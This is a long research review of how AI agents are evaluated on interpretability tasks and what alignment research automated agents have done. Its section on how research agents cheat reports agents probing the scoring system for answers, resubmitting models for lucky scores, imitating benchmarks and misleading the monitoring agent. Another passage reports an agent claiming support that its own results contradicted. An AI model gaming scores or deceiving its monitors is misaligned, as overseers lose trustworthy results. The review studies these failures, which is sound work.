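The keys also simplify the papers they come from. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes for IOI, while the key contains 18 heads in six, because it leaves out the Backup Name Movers. The entity-tracking key lists one head, L11H23, in three of its four groups, so an agent that put this head in only one would be hard to mark fairly.

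### What the final answer leaves out

Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. For example, in one run on IOI, the agent was studying L9H9, one of the Name Movers. The initial results were already very informative. In three example prompts, the head put 0.81 to 0.87 of its attention on the recipient's name. The logit lens often gave that name a probability above 0.9.

The agent proposed five explanations. The head might attend to the recipient of a gift, to anyone who isn't performing the current action, to whoever the sentence mentions first, or to a name at a certain position, or it might combine several of these cues. The agent then wrote prompts to tell these explanations apart. It tried verbs such as "talked to" and "listened to", reversed the order of the names, added a third person, and replaced the two people with a company and a client.

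In its final explanation, the agent said that L9H9 finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name. It added that the head works only for people, which the answer key doesn't mention. If this is true, the agent has learned something new about the head, but it gets no credit for this when its explanation is compared with the key. The one-shot baseline could get the same mark by describing the attention pattern it was shown.

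The comparison can also miss bad reasoning. The agent concluded that L9H9 carries structural information rather than the name's identity. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that Name Movers copy the name they attend to, or with the agent's own logit-lens results. A judge could reasonably accept the overall description because the agent had identified the head's main role.

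### Recall and guessing

Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the IOI circuit. Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. It correctly listed the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition Heads and the four Induction Heads by layer and number. It also listed all three Duplicate Token Heads, but added two heads that don't belong in that group.

GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized part of the circuit. It correctly named two of the Name Movers but got some other heads wrong and misattributed the work to Anthropic.

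This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. One exception was a one-shot answer that called L9H9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly, so an imperfect score isn't evidence that a model hasn't seen the answer.

Memory may also lead an agent to ignore its own results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that tried to replicate the IOI study. The circuit it tested retained −4.2% of the model's score, meaning that on average the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect it had memorised the expected conclusion.

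A model can also guess a circuit it doesn't remember. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the entity tracking circuit, it said every time that it didn't recognise it. It then suggested that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads move this information, and late heads find the requested box and copy out the object. This guess is broadly similar to the published account.

Claude guessed that the retrieval happens in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. That mistake wouldn't matter in the evaluation, because the agent is told which components to explain.

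The six circuits are similar, which makes guessing easier. In five of the six answer keys, one group of heads copies the answer to the final position, so an agent could guess this role for the later heads and often be right. The Greater-Than key has only two groups, one of four MLP layers and one of eight attention heads, so an agent that sorts the components by type gets every assignment right without running an experiment.

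### The noise test

To find out whether Claude relied on its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the system receives the true result, and at α = 1 it receives only the shuffled one. They applied this to all three kinds of evidence: logit-lens probabilities, attention weights, and the changes in probability caused by patching. They ran both systems on IOI in GPT-2 small at α = 0 and at six levels from 0.5 to 1, three times each.

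Component functionality accuracy barely changed at the lower noise levels and fell sharply only when α was above 0.7. The one-shot baseline followed the same pattern as the agent.

The drop at high noise is evidence that the systems weren't simply reciting the paper. If Claude had looked up each head by number and ignored everything else, shuffling the results wouldn't have lowered its scores.

The lack of a drop at lower noise is harder to interpret, because Claude might have been relying on memory or might have identified the real results despite the noise. Suppose the logit lens gives "Ryan" a probability of 0.90, and shuffling moves that probability to "gravel". At α = 0.7, the mixed result gives "gravel" about 0.63 and "Ryan" about 0.27. "Gravel" has the higher probability, but only "Ryan" appears in the prompt. A careful reader who saw this in several prompts would probably work out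 which number to trust.

Even the drop above 0.7 doesn't rule out memorisation. Claude may need to see some of the familiar pattern before it recalls the rest, and heavy noise would remove that cue. The agent's instructions also tell it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might follow nonsense results when they conflict with its memory, but still use its memory in an ordinary run, where the two agree.

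A more direct test would show the agent genuine results from one head under another head's label. For example, results from an Induction Head could be labeled L9H9, which is a known Name Mover. The agent would describe an Induction Head if it relied on the evidence and a Name Mover if it relied on memory.

### Swapping heads instead of comparing answers

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to score an agent's groups without a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should have little effect on the model. The researchers exchange the heads' QK parts, which determine where the heads attend, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They then do the same with the OV parts, which determine what the heads write. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

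dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. If swapping the QK parts gives a JSD of 0.04 and swapping the OV parts gives 0.09, the distance is ½ (√0.04 + √0.09) = ½ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25. Haklay and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of heads in a circuit using 40 examples of its task.

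They then used these distances to calculate a silhouette score for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its own group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.25 and b is 0.50, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The score for a grouping is the average of its heads' scores.

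| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
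| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The measure captures some real structure. The published groups score better than random ones on every task, and L10H0, a Name Mover, is closer to the other Name Movers than to heads with different roles. On four of the five tasks, runs with higher silhouette scores tended to match the published groups better. The rank correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small, but only 0.03 for the same task in Pythia.

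The agent still has no clear advantage over the baseline. Its average score is higher on two tasks and lower on three, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. So faulty answer keys can't fully explain the earlier tie.

In practice, someone could run an agent several times and keep the highest-scoring grouping. On three of the five tasks, the agent's best run scored higher than the published groups. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent understood those circuits better than the experts did. The acronym circuit, for example, has only eight heads, so moving one can change the score a lot.

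The low scores for the published groups are also a reason for caution. The highest is 0.21 out of a possible 1, and the groups for coloured objects score only 0.02. Either many of the groups are loose or swapping weights is a rough measure of shared function, and probably both. The measure is rough because heads that hardly affect the output will seem similar whatever they do, and heads with the same role in different layers may seem different because each is adapted to the residual stream at its own depth.

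The measure also applies only to attention heads and does not assess the explanations. An agent could group the heads perfectly, describe every group wrongly, and still get full marks. The measure does not prevent memorisation either, since an agent that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21. The best one-shot run on IOI also scored 0.21, although this could be a coincidence. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

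### What the other remedies cost

Testing an agent on a circuit published after its training cutoff protects against recall without making the test less realistic, because the model under study can be an ordinary one. Khan and colleagues did this with addition in Llama-3-8B. But the protection lasts only until developers train a new model on more recent text. Someone also has to work out the right answer first, and may repeat the kinds of mistakes made in earlier circuit research. The agent can still guess parts of a new circuit. If it sees a model add three numbers, it can reasonably assume that some attention heads carry them to the final token.

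Synthetic circuits, such as those in AgenticInterpBench, largely remove doubts about the answer key, but they are the least realistic test cases. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are more structured and more algorithmic than many mechanisms in ordinary models. Gemini led in task accuracy on the benchmark but not in explaining components in Llama.

Regenerating the model for each test makes recall less useful, but it can also make the test less realistic. In WeightBench, Marasini and colleagues create networks from new random seeds, then rotate and reorder their internal dimensions so that memorised positions are useless. The rotation and reordering don't reduce realism, because they don't change what a network computes. Training a new network for every test is a bigger constraint, because it is practical mainly for small networks.

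Researchers could similarly make published circuits harder to recall by renumbering the heads within each layer. This would not affect the model, because the outputs of the heads in a layer are added together. Claude would no longer be able to rely on knowing what L9H9 does, but it could still recognise an IOI sentence and guess that one of the later layers contains a Name Mover.

Scoring the process works on any model, so it needn't reduce realism. A reviewer or another agent checks whether the experiments ran and whether they support the conclusion, as Bai and colleagues did with the IOI replication. This would catch an agent that recited the right answer without testing it. But good experiments can still lead to a wrong explanation, so the answer needs to be checked too.

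Researchers can also grade predictions instead of explanations. In an evaluation by Anthropic, an agent reads a transcript of a model's behaviour and estimates the probability that a specific edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. The researchers then make the edit and compare the result with the estimate, so they need no published explanation and can use realistic cases. An agent that has memorised papers is unlikely to gain much from them when the transcript is new.

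An agent can make good predictions without understanding anything about the model's internals, so Anthropic compared agents that had interpretability tools with agents that didn't. In the main experiments, which used Claude Opus 4.8, the tools didn't improve the predictions.

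## What alignment research have AI agents already done?

AI agents have found training methods that reduce alignment failures in small language models, ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and improvements to SAE training. In each case, people gave the agents a score to improve, and the agents could test many ideas quickly. Agents have done much worse on open-ended AI research questions, where they can handle the engineering but make little progress towards an answer.

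### Supervising a stronger model

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak language model label the training data for a stronger one. The aim is for the strong model to learn the task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The score was the performance gap recovered:

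PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher score is the weak model's accuracy, the student score is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75.

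The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents, which could invent new methods and had far more working hours.

Some of the agents' methods used the strong model's internals. One, which reached 0.93, trained a probe without labels on the strong model's activations to find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. It then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak model agreed.

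After some retuning, the best method also worked for checking maths answers and code. Another method worked for maths but not code. The team tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think they may have set it up poorly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

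The 0.97 is probably too high as well. The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and see the score each time, so in effect they chose their methods using the test set.

### Training away ten alignment failures

A later study covers a wider range of problems and tests the results more carefully. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated alignment researchers (AARs) running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour.

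Five AARs work on one failure at a time. Four other agents first survey the published research. Each AAR then reads the survey and the results so far, chooses a method, and writes a short paper describing it before seeing how it performs. A monitoring agent reads the code and blocks methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. If the monitor approves, the AAR trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores it. The AARs share their results and repeat the process for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

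The score is called headroom closed. For each benchmark, it is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. For example, the target model for hallucination started at 0.577 on one benchmark, so a method that raised this to 0.80 would close 0.223 / 0.423, or 53%, of the headroom.

Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is their geometric mean, which stays low if even one benchmark barely improves. On sycophancy, the best method closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another. Its overall score of 26.4% implies that it closed only about 8% on the third. The arithmetic mean would have been about 36%.

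| Failure | Behaviour | Target model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows is false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in a disguised form | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
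| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
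| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

These percentages don't show which failures are hardest to fix in general, because both the models and the benchmarks differ from row to row.

### How far the improvements generalise

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the AARs. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements remained when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the originals.

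A further test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the AARs' methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure. On prompt injection, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the way to a perfect rating. The same deception method had closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well in Petri as the winner, so the AARs' later gains on the benchmarks may not have made the model any more honest in new situations.

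Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team of AARs optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the headroom on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

The improvements also had side effects. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The scoring program rejects a method if it clearly reduces the model's general knowledge, maths or instruction-following, but it usually can't detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

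The paper's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", without explanation. Other edits also narrow the claims. For example, the abstract now describes the human researchers' methods as "one-shot", and the introduction no longer describes the benchmarks as objective. The new title fits the evidence better, because every failure in the study already had several public benchmarks.

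### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea, but they couldn't test it, see a score or revise it, whereas an AAR could fix a mistake in the next round. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but some of those ideas might have needed only a small change.

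The AARs also benefited from having many attempts. If 150 methods all had no real effect, and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best method would still appear about 8 points better than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues point out this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Anthropic's summary of the study makes the gap between AARs and people look larger than it was. It compares the 85% of headroom that AARs closed on deception with 20% for people, but the 85% averages the AARs' best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. Anthropic also reports a fairer comparison, in which Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

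For deception, the best human idea and the best AAR method both trained the model on its own answers, so that it would give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The AARs mostly refined published techniques, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach.

Giving AARs a human idea to start from made no clear difference across 30 pairs of runs. Wen and colleagues had found that agents did much better when each received a different research direction, but those directions were deliberately vague. Chen and colleagues gave five AARs five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, and by about the 20th method the AARs were exploring no more widely than usual.

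Interpretability tools may have helped the AARs reduce sycophancy. The winning method steered a copy of the model away from sycophantic answers, then trained the original to match the copy. It closed 26.4% of the headroom. In another run, the AARs could still train a model to match a copy of itself but couldn't use steering or several other techniques, and the best method closed 18.7%. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be partly due to chance. Steering counts as interpretability in Pfau and Irving's broad sense, but the AARs didn't need to explain a circuit to use it.

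### Training a stronger model

To align their successors, AI systems will have to work on models more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues tried a modest version of this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on. That version had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 respectively on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

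Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the headroom on a Petri audit of ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72% on the same audit.

The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit, whereas the main experiments used Petri only as a final test. Anthropic's full training also has to produce good behaviour in many situations that the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply directly to overall alignment, and they didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

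In a similar experiment, twelve AARs spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter open model. The highest-scoring version of the model reached 48.0 out of 100, but the scoring program rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Had the researchers not checked for refusals, the AARs would have appeared more than twice as successful, but the model would have been less useful.

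### How research agents cheat

The agents in both studies sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. On the coding task, where they were supposed to learn from the weak model's labels, they ran the code to see whether it worked. On the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right.

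Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and after they changed the environment to prevent them, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

Chen and colleagues designed their system with this in mind. The AARs submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. After the runs, language models read the record of each of the 1,601 proposed methods, including the AAR's reasoning, and found attempted cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). Some involved more than one kind:

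- 26 resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.
- 10 built training data that imitated a benchmark.
- 8 tried to mislead the agent that approves methods, for example by describing a forbidden plan in more general terms.

None of the 39 became a reported result. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

The true number could be higher, because the monitors may have missed some attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but later models may not.

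People can miss cheating too. The post *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a fairly successful run by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, in which one agent spent some of its time gaming the metric. The researcher in charge knew the task well but didn't notice, and the team found the gaming only by analysing the logs.

### Improving sparse autoencoders

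The clearest case within interpretability is much smaller. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a researcher leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAE training overnight. The test was SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from about 16,000 known features, so a program can check whether an SAE has found them.

The main score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of an SAE feature's activations that are correct) and recall R (the share of the true activations that it catches):

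F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best existing SAE scored 0.88. Claude repeatedly chose an idea, implemented it, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote up the result. By morning, the score was 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, it reached 0.97, the same as a classifier trained on the correct answers.

Claude came up with two of the five improvements itself. For one, it adapted an algorithm from a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. An ordinary SAE computes its feature values in one step. Claude's version reconstructs the activation vector from those values, subtracts the reconstruction from the original, and uses the remainder to correct the values. The other three improvements came from the researcher's suggestions or options already in the researcher's code.

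Claude was less careful about interpreting its results. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, and Claude confidently concluded that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after the researcher suggested checking whether the code was running. It also tended to build on its early successes instead of trying something different.

Nobody has shown that the improvements help with real language models. When the researcher tried the correction step on a real model, it failed at its original strength, and at lower strengths its effect was hard to distinguish from noise. Testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000. The researcher suspects that Claude partly overfitted to the one synthetic model.

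Even a complete success would have automated only part of interpretability research. Claude built a better tool for finding features, but it didn't use the tool to explain anything about a language model.

### Open-ended research

These projects all started with a score, but many research questions don't have one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each question, and the papers' original authors then reviewed their work.

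The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both resulting papers. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that the agents hadn't made substantial progress on either question.

Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may be reluctant to accept another approach. But that experience also helps them recognise a weak answer, and both rejections were clear.

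An earlier attempt at open-ended research had more basic problems. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), a system of six agents tried to write four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. An experimental conference, which required an AI system as first author, accepted the fourth paper. The tasks and systems differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't directly measure progress. Still, by July, carrying out the experiments no longer seemed to be the main obstacle.

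### What the successful projects have in common

In the successful projects, people set the scoring method in advance, trials took little time or money, and the agents could make many attempts. For nine of the ten alignment failures, the AARs proposed more than 150 methods within two days. If each attempt took six days, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent working nonstop could make only about 60 a year, and someone would have to review each one.

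The open-ended projects lacked all of these conditions, so it's unclear which matters most. Researchers could test whether it's feedback by giving agents the same open-ended question with and without regular scores from an expert. If the scored agents did much better, the main problem would be a lack of feedback. If they did no better, the agents may be poor at choosing what to investigate.

The successes also relied on people to choose the scores. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that it measured the intended behaviour. Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work to become the main bottleneck as agents take over proposing and testing ideas.

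Some alignment problems will be hard to fit into this process. A newly discovered failure has no benchmark, and one that appears only after an agent has worked for several days can't be tested in 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Where nobody can devise a reliable way to score the work, agents may make the kind of undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

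Agents have therefore already automated some alignment research, although nobody has shown that they can explain a new circuit as well as an expert.

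## Does the gap between AI and human interpretability researchers predict progress in alignment research?

Nobody has shown that the gap between AI agents and human experts in interpretability predicts progress in alignment research. The closest evidence is a comparison of four models' interpretability scores with their general capability, which doesn't involve alignment research. Some connection is plausible, because agents need similar experimental skills for both. But a model with a large interpretability gap has already produced useful alignment results.

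### Calculating the gap

To calculate a gap, researchers need a score for an expert and a score for guessing. A simple definition is

gap = 1 − (agent − chance) / (expert − chance)

The fraction is the agent's share of the expert score. An agent that matches the expert has a gap of 0, and one that only guesses has a gap of 1.

Correcting for chance can make a big difference. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's tag accuracy on AgenticInterpBench was 0.79, while guessing from the component types scored 0.64. If the reference is a perfect score, the correction lowers Claude's share from 79% to (0.79 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 42%.

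The correction hardly matters on *SAEScientist-Bench*, because its selectivity and steering scores already allow for chance. A random feature would also get a Rank score of almost 0, because it would be inactive on most texts. The share is therefore just the agent's score divided by the score of Expert, the set of reference features. For Kimi K3, the best agent overall, the results are:

| | Kimi K3 | Expert | Share | Gap |
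|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 92.91 | 98.92 | 94% | 6% |
| Rank | 74.30 | 100 | 74% | 26% |
| Steering | 30.26 | 57.75 | 52% | 48% |
| Overall | 65.82 | 85.56 | 77% | 23% |

The 77% depends on how the three scores are combined. It is Kimi's average score divided by Expert's, which gives steering less than a quarter of the weight because Expert's steering score is low. Calculating Kimi's share of Expert's score separately for each of the three and averaging the results gives 74%. If steering counted for half, Kimi's share would be 68%. That weighting might make sense if finding causes matters more for safety than finding correlates.

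The weights also change the order of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol comes seventh of ten overall, mainly because of its low Rank score. If the overall score were the average of the selectivity and steering shares, Sol would come fourth, just ahead of Claude Opus 5, which is second overall under the current weights.

There is no correct set of weights, because someone looking for a feature to monitor would care most about selectivity, while someone trying to change a model's behaviour would care most about steering. Reporting the three gaps separately therefore makes more sense.

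### When agents beat the expert

An AI can score higher than the expert reference. On the real-estate task, Kimi's steering score was 94.4 and Expert's was 39.4, so Kimi's share was 240% and its gap was negative. If researchers averaged the shares from each task, one result like this could hide several failures. For example, shares of 240%, 30% and 30% average 100%, which looks like parity with the expert. Averaging the scores before dividing, as in the table above, reduces this problem.

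*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, bases its scale on the margin by which each agent beats or misses a human reference solution. The reference has no score of its own, because it is what agents are measured against, and agents' scores can keep rising after they surpass it. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, would pass the median task about half the time.

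A similar scale would suit interpretability if agents start to beat the reference regularly. It would still depend on how good the reference was.

### A gap in points and a gap in hours

A 23% gap in points doesn't show how much expert work the gap represents. Suppose an expert needed 20 minutes to find a feature that scores 66 and 180 minutes to find one that scores 86. An agent that scored 66 would have done the equivalent of the expert's first 20 minutes of work, so the gap in expert time would be 89%. If the expert instead needed 60 minutes to reach 66 and 70 minutes to reach 86, the gap in time would be only 14%.

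Measuring progress in hours also makes it easier to compare different kinds of work. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, scores on different benchmarks have no common scale. Researchers could measure agents' time horizons on circuit tracing and on other alignment tasks, then check whether they grow together.

But time horizons can be very imprecise. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

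For interpretability, measuring hours would mean paying experts to do the agents' tasks with the same tools and information. This would be expensive but would provide the fair human comparison that *SAEScientist-Bench* lacks.

### A correlation from four models

On a single benchmark, every agent is compared with the same expert score, so ranking agents by the gap gives the same order as ranking them by raw score. The expert score helps people interpret the result, but it doesn't help predict which agent will do better at something else.

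*SAEScientist-Bench* reports a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.800 between its overall score and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of general capability. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order, and −1 means that they put them in opposite orders. The result covers only four of the ten agents, because only their models had index scores measured at a comparable reasoning effort.

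| | Index | Overall | Selectivity | Rank | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.41 | 91.89 | 75.35 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.93 | 90.11 | 67.21 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.28 | 90.03 | 51.65 | 30.16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.57 | 86.78 | 69.49 | 22.43 |
| Correlation with index | | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The formula for the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

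where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Only Sol and Gemini are out of order on the overall score, by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings give a correlation of at least 0.8. A score unrelated to general capability would therefore produce a correlation this high one time in six. Kimi K3 isn't among the four models, and adding it would give a correlation between −0.1 and 0.9, depending on its rank on the index.

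*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. It looks at R-Judge, a test of whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. One R-Judge score, which credits models for not raising false alarms, had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but 0.16 across 20. A correlation of −0.64 between that score and another safety benchmark also disappeared when the number of models grew from 7 to 18.

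The correlation of 0.8 wouldn't be unusual even if more data confirmed it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It included only pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common, so it would have excluded the comparison in *SAEScientist-Bench*, which used fewer.

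### Too close to general capability, or too far from it

If an interpretability score correlates highly with general capability, it adds little to a forecast of progress in alignment research, because people already measure general capability.

The amount it adds can be expressed as a partial correlation, which compares interpretability with alignment research among models of equal general capability:

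r(IA·G) = (r_IA − r_IG × r_AG) / √((1 − r_IG²)(1 − r_AG²))

Here I is the interpretability score, A is performance on alignment research, G is general capability, and r_IA is the ordinary correlation between I and A. Suppose I and A each have a correlation of 0.8 with G. If general capability is all they share, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but their partial correlation will be 0. The 0.64 would therefore not be evidence that interpretability predicts alignment research beyond what general capability predicts.

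If the correlation between I and A were 0.75 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.11/0.36, or about 0.31. General capability alone would explain 64% of the variation in alignment research, and adding the interpretability score would raise this to 67%, a small improvement for the effort of running another benchmark.

A specialised score may not have much room to do better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for independent patterns in benchmark scores and found one large component, general capability. A second component was only borderline significant and seemed to separate models that are good at agentic tasks from those that are good at vision and maths. An interpretability score might partly measure this second component, since agents do interpretability by writing code and using tools.

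A low correlation with general capability would leave more room for the score to provide new information, but the score might also measure something irrelevant, or mostly noise. Benchmark designers can present either a high or a low correlation as a success. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning test unrelated to the Petri auditing tool, cites its close agreement with the Artificial Analysis index as evidence that it measures broad reasoning ability. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of visual understanding for agents, cites its weaker correlations of 0.44 to 0.67 with existing benchmarks as evidence that it measures something they miss.

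A distinctive score also needs to predict something else, and the spatial planning score in *AgentVQA* does. Across 12 models, its correlation with a separate benchmark of physical tasks in an interactive environment was 0.895. The equivalent for interpretability would be a strong correlation with success on alignment projects, but no one can calculate that from the published scores. Among the agents on *SAEScientist-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 have both done alignment experiments, but they worked on different problems.

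### Which kind of alignment work is circuit tracing?

The gap might predict progress in some kinds of alignment work much better than in others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work, and argues for tracking the automation of each separately.

Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments once the goal has been chosen. Conceptual research means using theory and judgement to work out what the goal should be, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work means making particular AI systems more aligned, for example by auditing their training data or supervising them during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

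Cotton-Barratt classifies benchmark design as conceptual because AI could automate the rest of empirical research without automating it. In practice, though, designing benchmarks is closely tied to running experiments and is often the hardest part.

The stages of circuit tracing fall under all three headings.

| Stage | Closest type | What current agents have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a behaviour and deciding what would explain it | Conceptual | Usually nothing, because people choose |
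| Finding the components | Empirical | Search for a circuit or feature |
| Explaining and testing them | Empirical | Form hypotheses and run experiments |
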